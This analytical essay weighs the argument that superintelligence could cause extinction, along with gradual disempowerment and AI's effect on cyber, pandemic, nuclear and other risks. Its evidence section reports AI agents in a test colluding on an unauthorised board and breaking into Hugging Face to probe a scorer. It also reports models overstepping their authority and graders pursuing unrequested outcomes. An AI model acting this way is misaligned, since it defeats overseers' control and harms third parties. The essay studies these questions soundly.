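Suppose a system's only goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle. Switching the system off or changing its goal would leave the ball at the bottom, so a capable planner has a reason to prevent both. MIRI says the same holds for almost any goal, so it thinks we can predict a conflict with people without knowing what the system's goal will be. People need air, water, food and sunlight, and a system could put the same matter and energy to other uses. It might also see people as a threat because they could build a rival superintelligence. Even a system that saw no such threat might kill people by accident. MIRI thinks the waste and heat from self-replicating industry could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

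The premise draws on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence doesn't guarantee good aims. It also assumes that a very capable system will have lasting aims of some kind. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* objects that the book never establishes this. A system might answer hard questions without pursuing any aim from one question to the next.

MIRI replies that long tasks require persistence, because in an unpredictable world a system can finish a large engineering project only if it returns to the objective whenever a plan fails. Customers want such systems, so companies are trying to build them. The *Changing Lanes* reviewer concedes that a later Anthropic report suggests something like wanting may have begun to appear. Anthropic asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would lead to punishment for the transcript's author. The models gave positive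 grades about 74 per cent of the time. When Anthropic said instead that a positive grade would lead to punishment, the figure fell to 3 per cent. If that description is right, the models were steering towards a result that nobody had asked for. The result looks like mercy, which is encouraging, but the models pursued it instead of doing the task they were assigned.

Transformer's *Book Review* also objects that humans are far more intelligent than monkeys yet keep them around, even where getting rid of them might suit human purposes better. MIRI would answer that an AI indifferent to humans would still be dangerous, just as builders who don't hate the crabgrass on a construction site still don't save it.

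Some optimists appeal to Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, under which even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone weaker. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 units of research or 100 units of goods, while a person can produce 1 unit of research or 10 units of goods. The AI gives up one unit of research for each unit of goods it makes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a unit. If the AI trades 5 units of research for the person's 10 units of goods, the person gains, and the AI saves 5 units of research an hour.

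But the person also uses land and energy. If machines using the same land and energy would yield 50 units of research an hour, the AI does better by taking the land and energy for itself. MIRI gives the example of horses. Once people had cars, they stopped "trading" with horses, which then survived only to the extent that people cared about them.

The horse example also shows that a little concern for people might be enough to keep them alive. A superintelligence that could use the whole output of the Sun would give up less than a billionth of it by leaving people the sunlight that falls on Earth. So extinction requires a system that has almost no concern for people, or one that acts on its concern in a way they wouldn't survive. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss many unlikely ways for humanity to survive in *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, but they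 consider death overwhelmingly more likely. How much confidence that judgement deserves depends on how far training misses the intended goals, which is the weakest part of the argument about goals.

### Whether a superintelligence would win

MIRI argues that AI won't stay at the human level for long. In the board game Go, AI went from never having won a match against a human professional to never losing one against the strongest in about a year. Transistors can also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a conflict between humans and superhuman AI to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

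Kraus objects that intelligence isn't the same as power. Companies could guard their models better, and laboratories their dangerous materials. Cheap, fast AI models could monitor the more powerful ones for signs of malicious behavior. Discovery also takes time, and the limits Amodei describes on how fast AI could cure diseases would apply to inventing weapons too.

MIRI accepts that experiments would slow down an AI that thinks thousands of times faster than people, but thinks it could get by with far fewer of them. Google's programmers test several designs a day, whereas the designers of space probes plan carefully because each test is slow and expensive. Every test would seem slow to an AI that fast, so it would plan as carefully as the probe designers do. It also wouldn't need to fight openly, because it could make itself indispensable and wait.

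By then there might be billions of other capable AI agents, and Kraus suggests that some of them would resist a takeover. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the agents to cooperate with each other and leave people out, because people wouldn't know how to keep any of them on their side. Kraus answers that the agents' alignment needn't be perfect to prevent a conspiracy that large. Who would win therefore depends partly on whether people can control AIs' goals, since people with reliable AI allies would be much harder to defeat.

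The premise is convincing for a system far more capable than all of humanity together, but much less so for the first systems somewhat better than the best human experts. A lot therefore depends on how quickly AI advances from the lower level to the higher one. In a comment on *The Problem*, a reader objects that the essay relies on a very fast transition, and says that three years of working with AI near the human level would make the chance of a takeover much harder to judge. The philosopher William MacAskill, in a comment under *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, one year will bring as much progress as three to five years at current rates. He also gives a 10 to 20 per cent probability to a much larger jump.

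### The first failure

Yudkowsky and Soares compare alignment with launching a space probe, because engineers can't reach a probe once it has left. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of NASA's $813 million Mars Observer, which fell silent after 330 days of flight, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser had leaked past a valve during the flight and collected in the feed lines, so restarting the engine caused an explosion. Tests on the ground hadn't revealed the fault. NASA could learn from the loss and build another probe, but nobody could do that after an extinction.

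The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the idea more precise in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He defines the critical point as, roughly, when AI systems first become able to kill or disempower all humans if they try. He adds "if there is one", because people might never let AI systems gain that ability.

The best objection comes from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In a passage that a commenter on *Irretrievability* quotes, he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. The second doesn't follow from the first, and Christiano expects people to learn a lot from trial and error. The Y2K computer bug partly supports this. Engineers had a fixed deadline and couldn't rehearse the real event, yet they found and fixed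 most of the faults in advance. The comparison is limited, though, because an AI might try to hide its faults from engineers.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that alignment has to hold under different conditions from those in which people work on it. They write in their book's supplement, quoted in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people have to align an AI "Before" it can kill them, and that the alignment must still hold "After". Kraus asks why there should be a clean break between systems weak enough to study and systems strong enough to take over. The *Non-review* answers that the break doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. An AI with a 10 per cent chance of success might attempt a takeover anyway because it expects stronger rivals to come later, and the attempt would warn people. But a system with a 95 per cent chance would still be in a situation no earlier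 system had faced.

Slow progress doesn't remove the boundary between safe and dangerous models, but it does make the models on either side more alike. If the last safe model and the first dangerous one are only a few months apart, what researchers have learned about the safe model's motives will probably apply to the dangerous one. Their findings about how the safe model behaves may not apply if it behaved that way because it had no chance of winning a conflict with humans.

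### How confident the argument can be

The argument works only if all four premises are true. If each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the probability that all four are true is about 81 per cent. For that probability to reach 90 per cent, the premises would have to average more than 97 per cent, and none of the replies above justifies that much confidence.

MIRI would object to this way of counting. It says that many different paths lead to disaster, like losing tickets in a lottery, so the optimists are the ones who need everything to go right. In a passage MacAskill quotes, Bensinger says it seems hard to be more than 90 per cent confident in the optimists' whole set of assumptions, which leaves at least a double-digit chance of ruin. MacAskill replies that the book doesn't argue for a 10 per cent chance of ruin. He thinks the risk of a takeover is high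 but not extremely high, and wants people to try many measures at once, including ways to slow AI development. He asks how anyone can be so confident that all present and future safety work, with AI helping, will be insufficient. Another commenter asks how anyone can be confident that it will be sufficient.

MacAskill and Bensinger are both right about the weaker claims. Their exchange gives strong reasons to think that building a superintelligence soon would be extremely dangerous, but not that it would almost certainly be fatal.

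The book's conclusion also applies only to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI, conditions Soares repeated on the podcast Clearer Thinking. According to the book's website, the title isn't a claim of complete certainty. The reviewer in *Book Review*, who agrees with nearly everything else, would add "probably" before "dies".

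Yudkowsky and Soares don't think that superintelligence must be bad. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky recalls that he spent several years trying to bring about AI as fast as possible, before he realised that alignment wouldn't happen automatically. He and Soares would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created minds smarter than its own. MIRI says that ways to build AI without the present defects should exist in principle, though finding them could take several generations of researchers. It therefore wants a worldwide halt and, as a first step, an "off switch", which is the means to find and shut down the most advanced AI projects.

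Yudkowsky and Soares are extremely pessimistic about superintelligence if it arrives soon and hopeful if it arrives much later. Their overall forecast also depends on politics. Suppose the chance of extinction is 90 per cent without a ban and zero with one, and the chance of a ban is 20 per cent. The overall chance of extinction is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent. Someone with those numbers would hold the uniformly bad view only if they also thought nearly all the other outcomes were worse than the baseline.

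### Gradual disempowerment

A halt that lasted until researchers had solved alignment would remove the danger that worries MIRI. It wouldn't remove the one that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Their argument, slightly condensed, has these steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, largely because they can't run without human work and thought.
2. AI will do this work better and more cheaply, and competition will push companies and governments to use it.
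3. Institutions that no longer need people will have less reason to serve them, and people will have fewer means of making them do so.
4. The loss of influence in one institution will speed up its loss in the others.
5. So people may permanently lose the ability to command resources or influence events, and might not survive this.

Kulveit and colleagues begin with the economy, arguing that if AI does the work, then by default the money stops going to workers. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent. Companies therefore make things like coffee for people who can pay for them, and most people can pay because someone needs their work.

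A state that lives on taxes from its citizens' labour has to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably willing to work, but a state that lives on taxes from AI profits doesn't. In the past, even terrible regimes depended on people to grow food, collect taxes and carry guns, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could remove this last safeguard, whose importance is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever lived without it.

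Their first step is partly true, but they may exaggerate how much depends on work. Retired people produce little, yet many rich countries spend more on them than on anyone else, because they vote, have savings, and have children who care about them. A defender can reply that retired people live in societies that still need workers, and that today's workers expect to retire one day. Nobody has seen how well pensions hold up in a country where no one works. Still, votes, property and affection clearly give people some support that doesn't depend on their work.

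It is hard to dispute that advanced AI will be able to do the work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other tasks, but this time there may be few left. The claim about competition is less certain. Companies have operated for generations under minimum wages, safety rules and taxes that their rivals elsewhere avoid, and many have done well. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist the pressure to lose out eventually, but that depends on the size of their rivals' advantage. A company can survive with costs 10 per cent above its rivals', but probably not with costs ten times as high.

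The next step is incomplete, because people can have an income without working. If they own the AI systems, or if the state shares out the profits, they can go on buying coffee, and companies will go on making it for them. Kulveit and colleagues accept this possibility. In what they call relative disempowerment, people might stay rich while AI systems made more and more of the economic decisions. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people could no longer afford necessities. That could happen only if someone let the AI systems, or the companies they ran, spend money on their own behalf. A government could forbid this, as long as people still controlled the government.

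For this reason the argument depends most on the claim that losses in one institution spread to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can use the money to influence laws and public opinion in ways that help them replace more workers. But influence can also run the other way, because people who lose their jobs keep their votes, and for some years the police and the army would still consist of people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. If mass unemployment led to strikes, a financial crisis or a change of government, progress might well be interrupted, and people would have another chance to change the rules.

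An obedient and very capable AI adviser could help a voter find out what was happening and what to do about it. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that understanding a collective problem doesn't solve it. A minister may know that handing decisions to AI weakens the public and still do it because a rival country already has.

Gradual disempowerment is a serious possibility but far from inevitable. It requires people to fail to protect their influence while they still can, which might happen if each step made them richer. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but don't put it close to certainty. They consider it an enormous loss of human potential even if people live comfortably without power. Others might call that outcome mixed, especially if they care more about how well people live than about who decides.

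### Evidence from 2026

In September 2026, people who build AI warned of its dangers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI, his former employer, of racing to build systems they can't fully control or understand. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, he said his colleagues earnestly believed that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Christiano, despite his disagreements with Yudkowsky, now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

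Cynics quoted in the same debate suspect that large AI companies stress the dangers to attract rules that would keep out new competitors. That motive doesn't explain why a researcher would resign, and these researchers have also seen systems that the public hasn't. But their warnings are opinions about the argument as a whole, and don't show which of its premises are true.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is better evidence. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the company during one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. The research organisation METR investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the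 attack. METR thought the agents' main motive was to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, more than to steal the answers.

This supports the claim that developers lack precise control over goals, since OpenAI wanted the agents to do the test, not investigate the scoring. It also fits the claim that harmless-looking goals can lead to harmful actions. Breaking into Hugging Face was useful to the agents for something else, so they didn't need a wish to hurt it. The messages are evidence against Kraus's hope that AI agents would keep one another in check, although about 500 agents didn't take part. We can't tell from METR's count alone whether those agents refused or just never had a reason to join.

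The attack is weaker evidence about lasting goals. The agents were being tested on hacking, so breaking into computers was close to their task, and an interest in one test's scoring is very different from a plan to control the future. People also repaired the failure. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company traced it to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had made it public. OpenAI then contained the agents, promised closer monitoring and paused some training. An optimist can call this learning from mistakes, although the developer found out after the victim did.

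OpenAI later shelved the public release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of its authority in internal tests. So months after the attack, a leading AI company still couldn't get its newest model to respect limits reliably. But the tests did find the fault, and OpenAI held back a valuable release because of it, which somewhat supports Kraus's view that developers won't let a disaster happen through inattention. The case isn't evidence about models that behave well in tests and badly afterwards, the kind MIRI fears most.

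Other results favour the optimists more directly. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers, AI systems that do research themselves, had mitigated ten alignment failures they were given as targets. This counts against the claim that any AI able to help with alignment would already be too dangerous to use. The evidence is modest, because mitigating a failure isn't the same as removing its cause, and because people can only set a failure as a target if they already know about it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to be useful for finding problems but doubt that it can supply a solution that still holds for a superintelligence. The ten mitigations don't settle whether it can, because they were made on systems that people can safely study.

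This evidence bears on how much people learn from the AI failures they survive. Christiano's objection becomes stronger if researchers can predict how the next generation of models will misbehave and their remedies keep working as the models improve, while Yudkowsky's argument becomes stronger if each generation fails in ways that researchers could not have foreseen from the last. The evidence can't show whether a superintelligence would win, because nobody has built one. It also can't show directly that the first critical failure would be beyond repair, because people could survive and study every failure so far.

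The incidents also have little bearing on the argument about gradual disempowerment, because it assumes AI that follows instructions. Better alignment could speed the process up, since employers and governments will hand more decisions to systems they trust. David Krueger, a co-author of the paper, told the Los Angeles Times that people already delegate to AI decisions about whom to kill in war. To test the argument, researchers would need to track what share of national income goes to workers, who makes the important decisions in companies and governments, and whether people can still reverse those decisions when they object.

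## How AI could raise and lower other dangers

Humanity already faces dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, and AI could make some of them worse and others easier to handle. Yudkowsky (2008) discussed both effects in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that matters would be simple if AI were "a pure liability". He argued that people who underestimate the power of intelligence will underestimate the good it can do as well as the harm, and may overlook their best hope of surviving other dangers.

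He also described what he called the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that doesn't mean the future will contain one, because the superintelligence might not want to. People make the same mistake when they argue that we should build AI because it could cure diseases, or that we shouldn't because it could wipe us out. Both arguments assume that AI will do what it could do, and leave out motives. For most of the dangers below, the motives that matter are human. AI that can design a vaccine lowers the risk of a pandemic only if somebody makes the vaccine and gets it to people in time, and AI that can help design a virus raises the risk only if somebody wants to release one.

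### Risk factors and security factors

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), separates dangers from the conditions that make them more or less likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use his definition of a risk factor in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. A risk factor is a situation or event that may not be an existential risk in itself, but that raises the chance of an existential catastrophe or weakens people's ability to respond to one. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might not kill everyone but could push the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to develop worse ones. A security factor, such as a good system for spotting new diseases, does the opposite.

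The size of a risk factor is how much total risk would fall without it. Suppose a century has a 20 per cent chance of a great-power war, and the chance of existential catastrophe that century is 10 per cent with such a war and 5 per cent without one.

- Risk as things stand: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 5% = 6%
- Risk with no chance of war: 5%

The prospect of war adds one percentage point to the total chance of catastrophe. If AI halved the chance of war, the total would fall from 6 to 5.5 per cent. But if AI also made wars more dangerous, so that a century with one had a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total would return to 6 per cent. A fall in the number of wars would therefore not be enough to show that AI had made the world safer.

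### The offence-defence balance

For dangers that involve an attacker, a lot depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a technology helps attackers more than defenders. The term comes from the study of war, where it usually describes two particular states and a particular territory. In *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, O'Keefe points out that, unlike the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, the balance isn't a property of the whole world. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* goes further and calls it a misconception that AI and biotechnology have any single balance. That seems right, since the same AI model could help banks more than it helps thieves, but help poisoners more than it helps hospitals.

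Some optimists argue that the balance between attack and defence hardly ever changes. The rate of death in war shows almost no long-run trend between 1400 and 2013, despite all the new technology, and computer viruses have never threatened a large part of the internet economy. O'Keefe replies that deaths are a poor measure. Theory predicts more wars when attack is easy but longer ones when defence is easy, and long wars such as the First World War can kill a great many people. A commenter on *The offense defense balance rarely changes* objects to the virus evidence on similar grounds, arguing that people put valuable things online only if they can mostly defend them. If attack became easier, part of the harm would be online services that nobody dared to build, which a count of successful attacks would not include.

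The balance can also shift within one field as both sides improve. Suppose attackers and defenders search a program separately for security flaws, and each side has the same chance of finding any given flaw. If defenders immediately repair every flaw they find, attackers can use only the flaws they find that defenders miss, but if nobody installs the repairs, attackers can use every flaw they find.

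| Chance of finding each flaw | Usable flaws, with immediate repairs | Usable flaws, with no repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 |

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expects AI to favour defence in cybersecurity eventually, because defenders would patch every vulnerability. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* gives his argument. Better tools on both sides help attackers at first and defenders later if vulnerabilities are patched immediately, but they help only attackers if vulnerabilities are not patched.

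Real systems fall between these extremes. A web browser can update itself within days, but a hospital scanner or a water plant may run the same software for years, because updating it means shutting down the equipment and testing it again. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so systems that are slow to install it can be more exposed until they do. All this assumes that attackers and defenders have similar abilities, which they wouldn't in a conflict between people and a misaligned superintelligence.

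### Cyberattack

In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release because of its hacking ability. AISI tested it on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. The network had no staff watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies more to poorly guarded networks than to well-guarded ones. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), AISI found that the newest models had exceeded its earlier trend.

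A later result is more worrying. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that AISI tested an early version of OpenAI's Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, and the targets were outside the assigned task, so the increase may reflect a greater tendency to overstep as well as greater skill.

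Defenders have also used these models. Mozilla ran an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on the code of its Firefox browser, and in April 2026 it announced that Firefox 150 contained fixes for 271 vulnerabilities the model had found. *Would AI technology favor offense or defense in a conflict?* notes that an AI system at Google's security team Project Zero found a bug in an experimental version of SQLite, a database program, before that version was widely used.

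Mozilla's repairs protect real users, whereas AISI's attacks took place in simulations, though the attack on Hugging Face was real. But we can't tell from the number of flaws how many attacks the repairs will prevent, and Firefox is close to the best case for defence because it has expert staff and automatic updates. The evidence so far fits the idea that AI will help defenders of well-maintained software and hurt everyone who is slow to update.

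A cyberattack is unlikely to cause human extinction directly. It matters for the long run mostly because it could make other disasters more likely. For example, hackers could steal a dangerous AI model, or an intrusion into a country's missile warning system could start a war by mistake.

### Engineered pandemics

AI could raise the risk of a deliberate pandemic by giving more people the knowledge to make a dangerous virus. Very few people want to start a pandemic, and most of them lack the skill, so spreading that skill could increase the risk a lot. AI could also lower the risk by detecting outbreaks earlier, developing tests and treatments faster, and helping companies that sell synthetic DNA to recognise suspicious orders.

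Even with AI's help, a vaccine may come too late. An outbreak that doubles every five days grows a millionfold in 100 days, and the COVID vaccines took far longer than that. Some defences, such as cleaner indoor air and stocks of good masks, can work before anyone identifies the virus. These may be the most reliable protection, but they depend more on money and building work than on intelligence, so AI doesn't help with them as much.

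The biologist Kevin Esvelt contends that present and near-future language models may make the danger worse, but the philosopher David Thorstad disagrees. The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). Of the 153 novices in the trial, some had access to AI models and the others had only the internet. Both groups tried laboratory tasks of the kind that virus research requires. The main endpoint was completing the core sequence of tasks, and 5.2 per cent of the AI group did so, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group.

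That is about four people against five, so the trial's main measure shows no sign that AI helped. But with so few successes, the trial couldn't have detected a moderate effect. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range for AI's effect on the success rate, from a fall of nine percentage points to a rise of six, which would nearly double the rate. The trial is good evidence against the claim that the models of mid-2025 could turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, but only weak evidence against smaller effects.

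The trial also can't show what later models would do. The models it tested were more than a year old by October 2026, and no comparable trial of 2026 models had appeared by then. It also can't show how much AI helps trained biologists, who can already do the laboratory work and might need other help. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic said that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it fell short of the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. This is a developer's assessment of its own product and is much harder to check than a trial, but it concerns a far more capable model and a more dangerous group of users.

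### Nuclear war

Nuclear powers deter each other because each expects to have enough weapons left after an attack to strike back. AI could weaken that expectation by helping a country track its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers. A rival that feared losing them all in a surprise attack would be tempted to fire first in a crisis. AI could also speed up military decisions until leaders had no time to question a warning of an attack.

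On the other hand, AI could make warnings more accurate and help inspectors check that countries are keeping to arms treaties. A false alarm in 1983 shows how AI could either lower or raise the danger. A Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, apparently because it had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed that the alarm was false and reported it as a malfunction. Better detection software might never have raised the alarm, but if software had been doing Petrov's job, it might have passed the alarm on as real.

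Strengthening defence can sometimes increase danger. A country with a perfect shield against missiles could attack others without fear of retaliation, so its rivals might attack before the shield was ready. Technology that protects people in a pandemic, such as vaccines, doesn't usually have this drawback, because it doesn't threaten other countries.

AI could also affect the chance of war before any army uses it. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that belief in an AI arms race can do harm even if it is mistaken. Governments that think they are in a race may cut back on safety, refuse to cooperate on other problems and invest in autonomous weapons. The argument is plausible, but rivalry doesn't always have that result. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms-control treaties during the Cold War, partly because their arms race frightened them. Nobody has measured these effects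 for AI, so it is hard to say whether AI has made nuclear war more or less likely so far.

### Asteroids and other natural hazards

AI's effect on natural hazards is probably good but small. Ord estimates that natural hazards have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction or an irrevocable collapse of civilisation in a century, according to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020). He bases this on humanity having already survived for about 2,000 centuries. The chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion if the risk had been 1 per cent a century, compared with 82 per cent if it had been 1 in 10,000.

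This record, like humanity's survival of its own inventions, is weaker evidence than it looks, but other species provide a check. Mammal species typically last about a million years, or 10,000 centuries, which suggests a natural risk similar to Ord's estimate.

AI could help astronomers find dangerous asteroids and engineers deflect them. It might also help people grow food after a huge volcanic eruption. But even if AI removed every natural hazard, the total risk this century would fall by only a hundredth of a percentage point. If AI also added a tenth of a percentage point of risk, the increase would be ten times as large as the reduction. The benefit would grow if the protection lasted for many centuries.

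AI could also make this danger worse, because anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also steer one towards it. Yudkowsky's chapter mentions the lack of spacecraft that could do this as one reason early humans survived for so long. Large natural impacts are so rare that even a slight chance of misuse could outweigh the protection. It may be safer to find the asteroids first and build the means to deflect them only when one is heading for the Earth.

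### Tyranny

AI makes it much cheaper for a tyrant to find out who is plotting against him. A secret police force once needed people to listen to calls and read letters, so it had to choose whom to watch. AI can go through everyone's calls and letters at once. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe the spread of facial and voice recognition, software that predicts where crime will occur, and systems meant to read people's emotions from their faces. They cite a 2018 report by the AI Now Institute, a New York research group, which found that AI's role in surveillance had expanded immensely in the United States, China and many other countries.

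The main long-run worry is lock-in, a state of affairs that becomes very hard to reverse. Past tyrannies ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or another country defeated them. AI soldiers and officials wouldn't change sides if they were loyal to the regime, and AI could carry on a dead ruler's policies. If such a regime controlled the whole world, no other country could defeat it.

AI could also protect freedom. Journalists can use it to search leaked documents, and citizens can use it to check what officials tell them. Better software security makes private messages harder to intercept. Good AI may also help a democracy govern itself better and defend itself against a dictatorship. However, governments control the police, and often the cameras and communication networks. Protesters with excellent AI advice still have to meet each other, and surveillance can prevent that. So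 AI may help rulers more than their opponents where power is already concentrated, and help citizens more where courts and elections still limit the government. This could make both dictatorships and democracies more stable.

Measures against other dangers can make the danger of tyranny worse. The constant surveillance that Bostrom considers would help stop an engineered pandemic, but a tyrant could also use it.

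### Suffering on a vast scale

Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, discuss suffering risks, or s-risks, which are risks of severe suffering on a scale far greater than all the suffering on Earth so far. They have in mind a civilisation that has spread through space and contains enormous numbers of minds, many of them perhaps digital. In a large enough population, even a tiny miserable fraction could suffer more than everyone in history put together.

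Sotala and Gloor distinguish a future like that from two others. In one, mostly unhappy lives outnumber mostly happy ones at some point in time. In the other, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among everyone who will ever live. Many moral views would count that last outcome as worse than extinction. They differ about the first of the three futures, because some would accept a miserable minority if avoiding it meant losing a much larger number of happy lives.

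Sotala and Gloor argue that a technologically advanced civilisation could cause great suffering even if hardly anyone wanted it. They cite an estimate that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, many of them from factory farms, which exist because they produce meat cheaply. Factory farming might also end for reasons of efficiency if growing meat from cells became cheaper, much as machines reduced the demand for slave labour. But the more efficient method may not always be the kinder one. Sotala and Gloor give Bostrom's example of a future economy run by digital copies of human minds, in which anxious workers might be more productive than happy ones. Competition would then favour employers who kept their workers anxious. The economist Robin Hanson expects such workers to be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor note that his prediction assumes happier workers are more productive.

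A superintelligence could prevent these outcomes if it became what Bostrom calls a singleton, the single highest decision-maker in the world. It could stop people from torturing digital minds for entertainment, and it could prevent competition that forces everyone to sacrifice their values. But a superintelligence could also cause suffering on the same scale:

- It might build huge numbers of worker minds that can feel pain. Pain guides the behaviour of animals, and may be the simplest way to guide the behaviour of other minds.
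- It might run simulations of people or animals so detailed that the simulated beings are conscious, and then put them through terrible experiences to see what happens.
- It might create minds and threaten to hurt them in order to blackmail someone who cares about them.

Even a well-meant design could lead to suffering. A superintelligence that cared only about humans might ignore the suffering of its own workers. One that wanted to create as much happiness as possible might colonise space with robots that suffer, because robots that don't would take longer to design. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that 100 trillion potential lives are lost for each second that colonisation is delayed. An AI that accepted this estimate would have a strong reason to hurry.

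It is very uncertain whether digital minds can suffer. If even simple programs can, an indifferent superintelligence might create vast numbers of suffering minds without trying to. If suffering requires a special kind of self-awareness, this would happen much less often. Sotala and Gloor consider s-risks comparable to extinction in severity and probability. Their argument about severity is strong, at least for futures with more misery than happiness, but on probability they mostly show that such futures are possible and that nothing rules them out. Their remedy, a singleton powerful enough to prevent cruelty everywhere, would be impossible to remove if it turned out to be cruel itself.

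### Small harms that add up

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen think that even current AI can raise existential risk by making other dangers worse. For example, they argue that technology companies have become so powerful that governments struggle to regulate them. In 2021, the Australian government proposed a law to make Facebook and Google pay for news. Before the two sides reached an agreement, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. A government that can't regulate a company's news service may also struggle to regulate its most dangerous AI.

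Kasirzadeh (2024) develops a similar idea, the accumulative hypothesis, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. She contrasts it with the decisive hypothesis, according to which an AI catastrophe would be a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. According to the accumulative hypothesis, AI first causes many smaller disruptions, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and job losses. These make one another worse and gradually weaken the institutions that people rely on in an emergency. Civilisation then collapses after a shock that a healthy society would have survived, and it never recovers. Unlike gradual disempowerment, which could happen while the economy kept growing, the accumulative hypothesis requires a collapse.

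The accumulative hypothesis requires damage to accumulate faster than people can repair it and the resulting collapse to be permanent. Both are doubtful. Banks, courts and newspapers adapt to new kinds of fraud and falsehood, and AI can help them. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen deliberately omit most of AI's benefits, so their paper identifies ways AI could raise risk without claiming that it does so overall. As for permanence, the Black Death killed at least a third of the people in Europe, and Europe recovered. Kasirzadeh could reply that medieval villages grew their own food, whereas modern cities would starve without electricity and transport. That makes a terrible collapse easier to imagine, but it might still leave survivors who could rebuild. Accumulating damage is more convincing as a way AI could make society less able to cope with a pandemic or a war than as a complete path to existential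 catastrophe.

### Developing protection first

If people can't stop a dangerous technology, they might still be able to develop protection against it first. Bostrom uses the term "differential technological development" for trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive. Yudkowsky's chapter explains why this is more practical than a ban. A single group can speed up a useful technology, but slowing down a dangerous one takes the cooperation of most developers, and stopping it takes all of them.

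The main objection, which Yudkowsky raises himself, is that weapons tend to come before defences because they are simpler to make. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and people used smallpox as a weapon before anyone had a vaccine. A defence has to work against every likely attack, while a weapon only has to work in one way. If this pattern holds, people who want the defence to be ready first have to start earlier than the attackers and put in much more effort.

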